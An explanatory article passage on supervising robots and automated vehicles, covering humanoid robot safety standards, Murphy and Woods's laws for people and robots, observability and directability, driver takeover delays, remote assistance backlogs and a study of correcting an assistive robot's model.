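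In China, a draft plan from the industry ministry also calls for at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the ministry announced a consultation on proposals to start writing mandatory national standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, as 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that the adaptation of safety standards lags behind the technology.

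### Three laws for people and robots

Murphy and Woods's 2009 alternatives to Asimov's laws rely partly on people for protection. The first law holds those who deploy a robot to the highest standards of safety and ethics. In practice, it requires a safety plan, emergency checklists and a prepared response to predictable problems such as a lost wireless connection.

The second law requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. It might ignore a hacker and ask somebody who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. A pharmacist may change a hospital robot's delivery, but a visitor may not. The robot should still slow down if the visitor says that somebody is behind the trolley. If a designer used roles to filter out information as well as orders, the robot would lose some of the best evidence that its model is wrong.

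Under the third law, a robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it transfers control smoothly and follows the other two laws. For example, Woods says in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that a robot should not drive off a ledge unless a person needs it to. In November 2026, China's science ministry released guidelines that similarly ask developers for ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

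Murphy and Woods don't think people should always be able to take over. They accept that an aircraft may refuse some of the pilot's commands when there are only moments to react. This is reasonable if the aircraft's model is right, but the 737 MAX crews were trying to counteract a program whose model was wrong. Designers have to decide in advance whether the pilot or the program has final control, without knowing which will be in error.

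### Seeing what a machine is doing and changing it

According to Dekker and Woods, a supervisor needs to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next (observability), and to be able to change its behaviour, ideally without taking over completely (directability).

A machine that is wrong, strong and silent is hard to supervise. The supervisor first has to recognise that its actions don't fit the situation. Because the machine is silent, there is little evidence of this until the effects appear, and by then there may be several possible causes. Because it is strong, it keeps acting while the supervisor works out the cause, so the problem grows and the remaining options for recovery run out. The supervisor also has to switch from watching to acting just as the work speeds up.

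The Digit 5 gives visual and audible signals before it moves, which helps people predict its next action. Seeing what the robot believes would help them more. For example, the delivery robot could project a mark on the floor beside every person on its object list. A porter who could see the nurse behind the trolley, but no mark, would know that the robot had missed the nurse. The porter would then need a quick way to respond, such as a stop button within reach or a spoken warning that the robot accepts.

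### Late takeovers and remote help

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of automated driving and found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 54 metres in that time. Many of these drivers had received a takeover request. A car that doesn't detect its own error about the road makes no such request, so the driver first has to notice the problem, which Uber's test operator in Tempe did too late.

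Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff whom the cars can ask for help, but answers can be delayed when many cars ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them asked for confirmation first. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, that the surge of requests created a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

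One event had left many cars uncertain at the same time. Suppose each of 100 robots sends one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. One person can answer them all with ten minutes to spare if the questions are spread out, but if they all arrive together, the last robot waits 50 minutes for its answer.

The San Francisco cars detected that they needed help. A car that misreads a collision, as the Cruise taxi did, may not request it. Remote staff could catch the error only by checking the car's report against the camera images, and they might have only seconds. Murphy and Woods also warned that remote operators work with a time delay and often through poor interfaces, and may be tired or overloaded.

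### When the supervisor is wrong about the robot

A person who sees the scene correctly can still misjudge what the robot's model contains. A porter may see the robot's camera pointing at a nurse and assume the nurse is on its object list. The porter then sees no reason to intervene, despite knowing where the nurse is and where the robot is heading, which is enough to prevent an accident.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, developed a way to expose such misunderstandings. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The user may wrongly think that the robot

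- knows a kind of object, such as a pineapple;
- has detected a particular object in front of it;
- has learned an action, such as cutting an apple; or
- can carry out an action now, although by its own records a condition is missing.

The user can also be wrong in the other direction and ask why the robot can't do something that it can do.

When the user asks why an action isn't available, a language model compares the question with the robot's lists of objects, facts and actions, and explains the difference. If the explanation is that the robot can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes the stored fact. If the robot has missed an object, the language model may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

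Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It was right every time when the robot had failed to detect an object, and in about 79 percent of cases when a condition for an action was missing. Some errors came from names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes identified it as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy for missing conditions to 92 percent. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the explanations help users.

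People start the exchange by asking a question when a robot fails to do what they expect, so a delivery robot that drives past a trolley without hesitating gives them little reason to ask. The correction is also only as reliable as the person's knowledge. If a nurse who has just heard that the corridor is empty tells the robot so, the software could delete a correct entry for a patient there.
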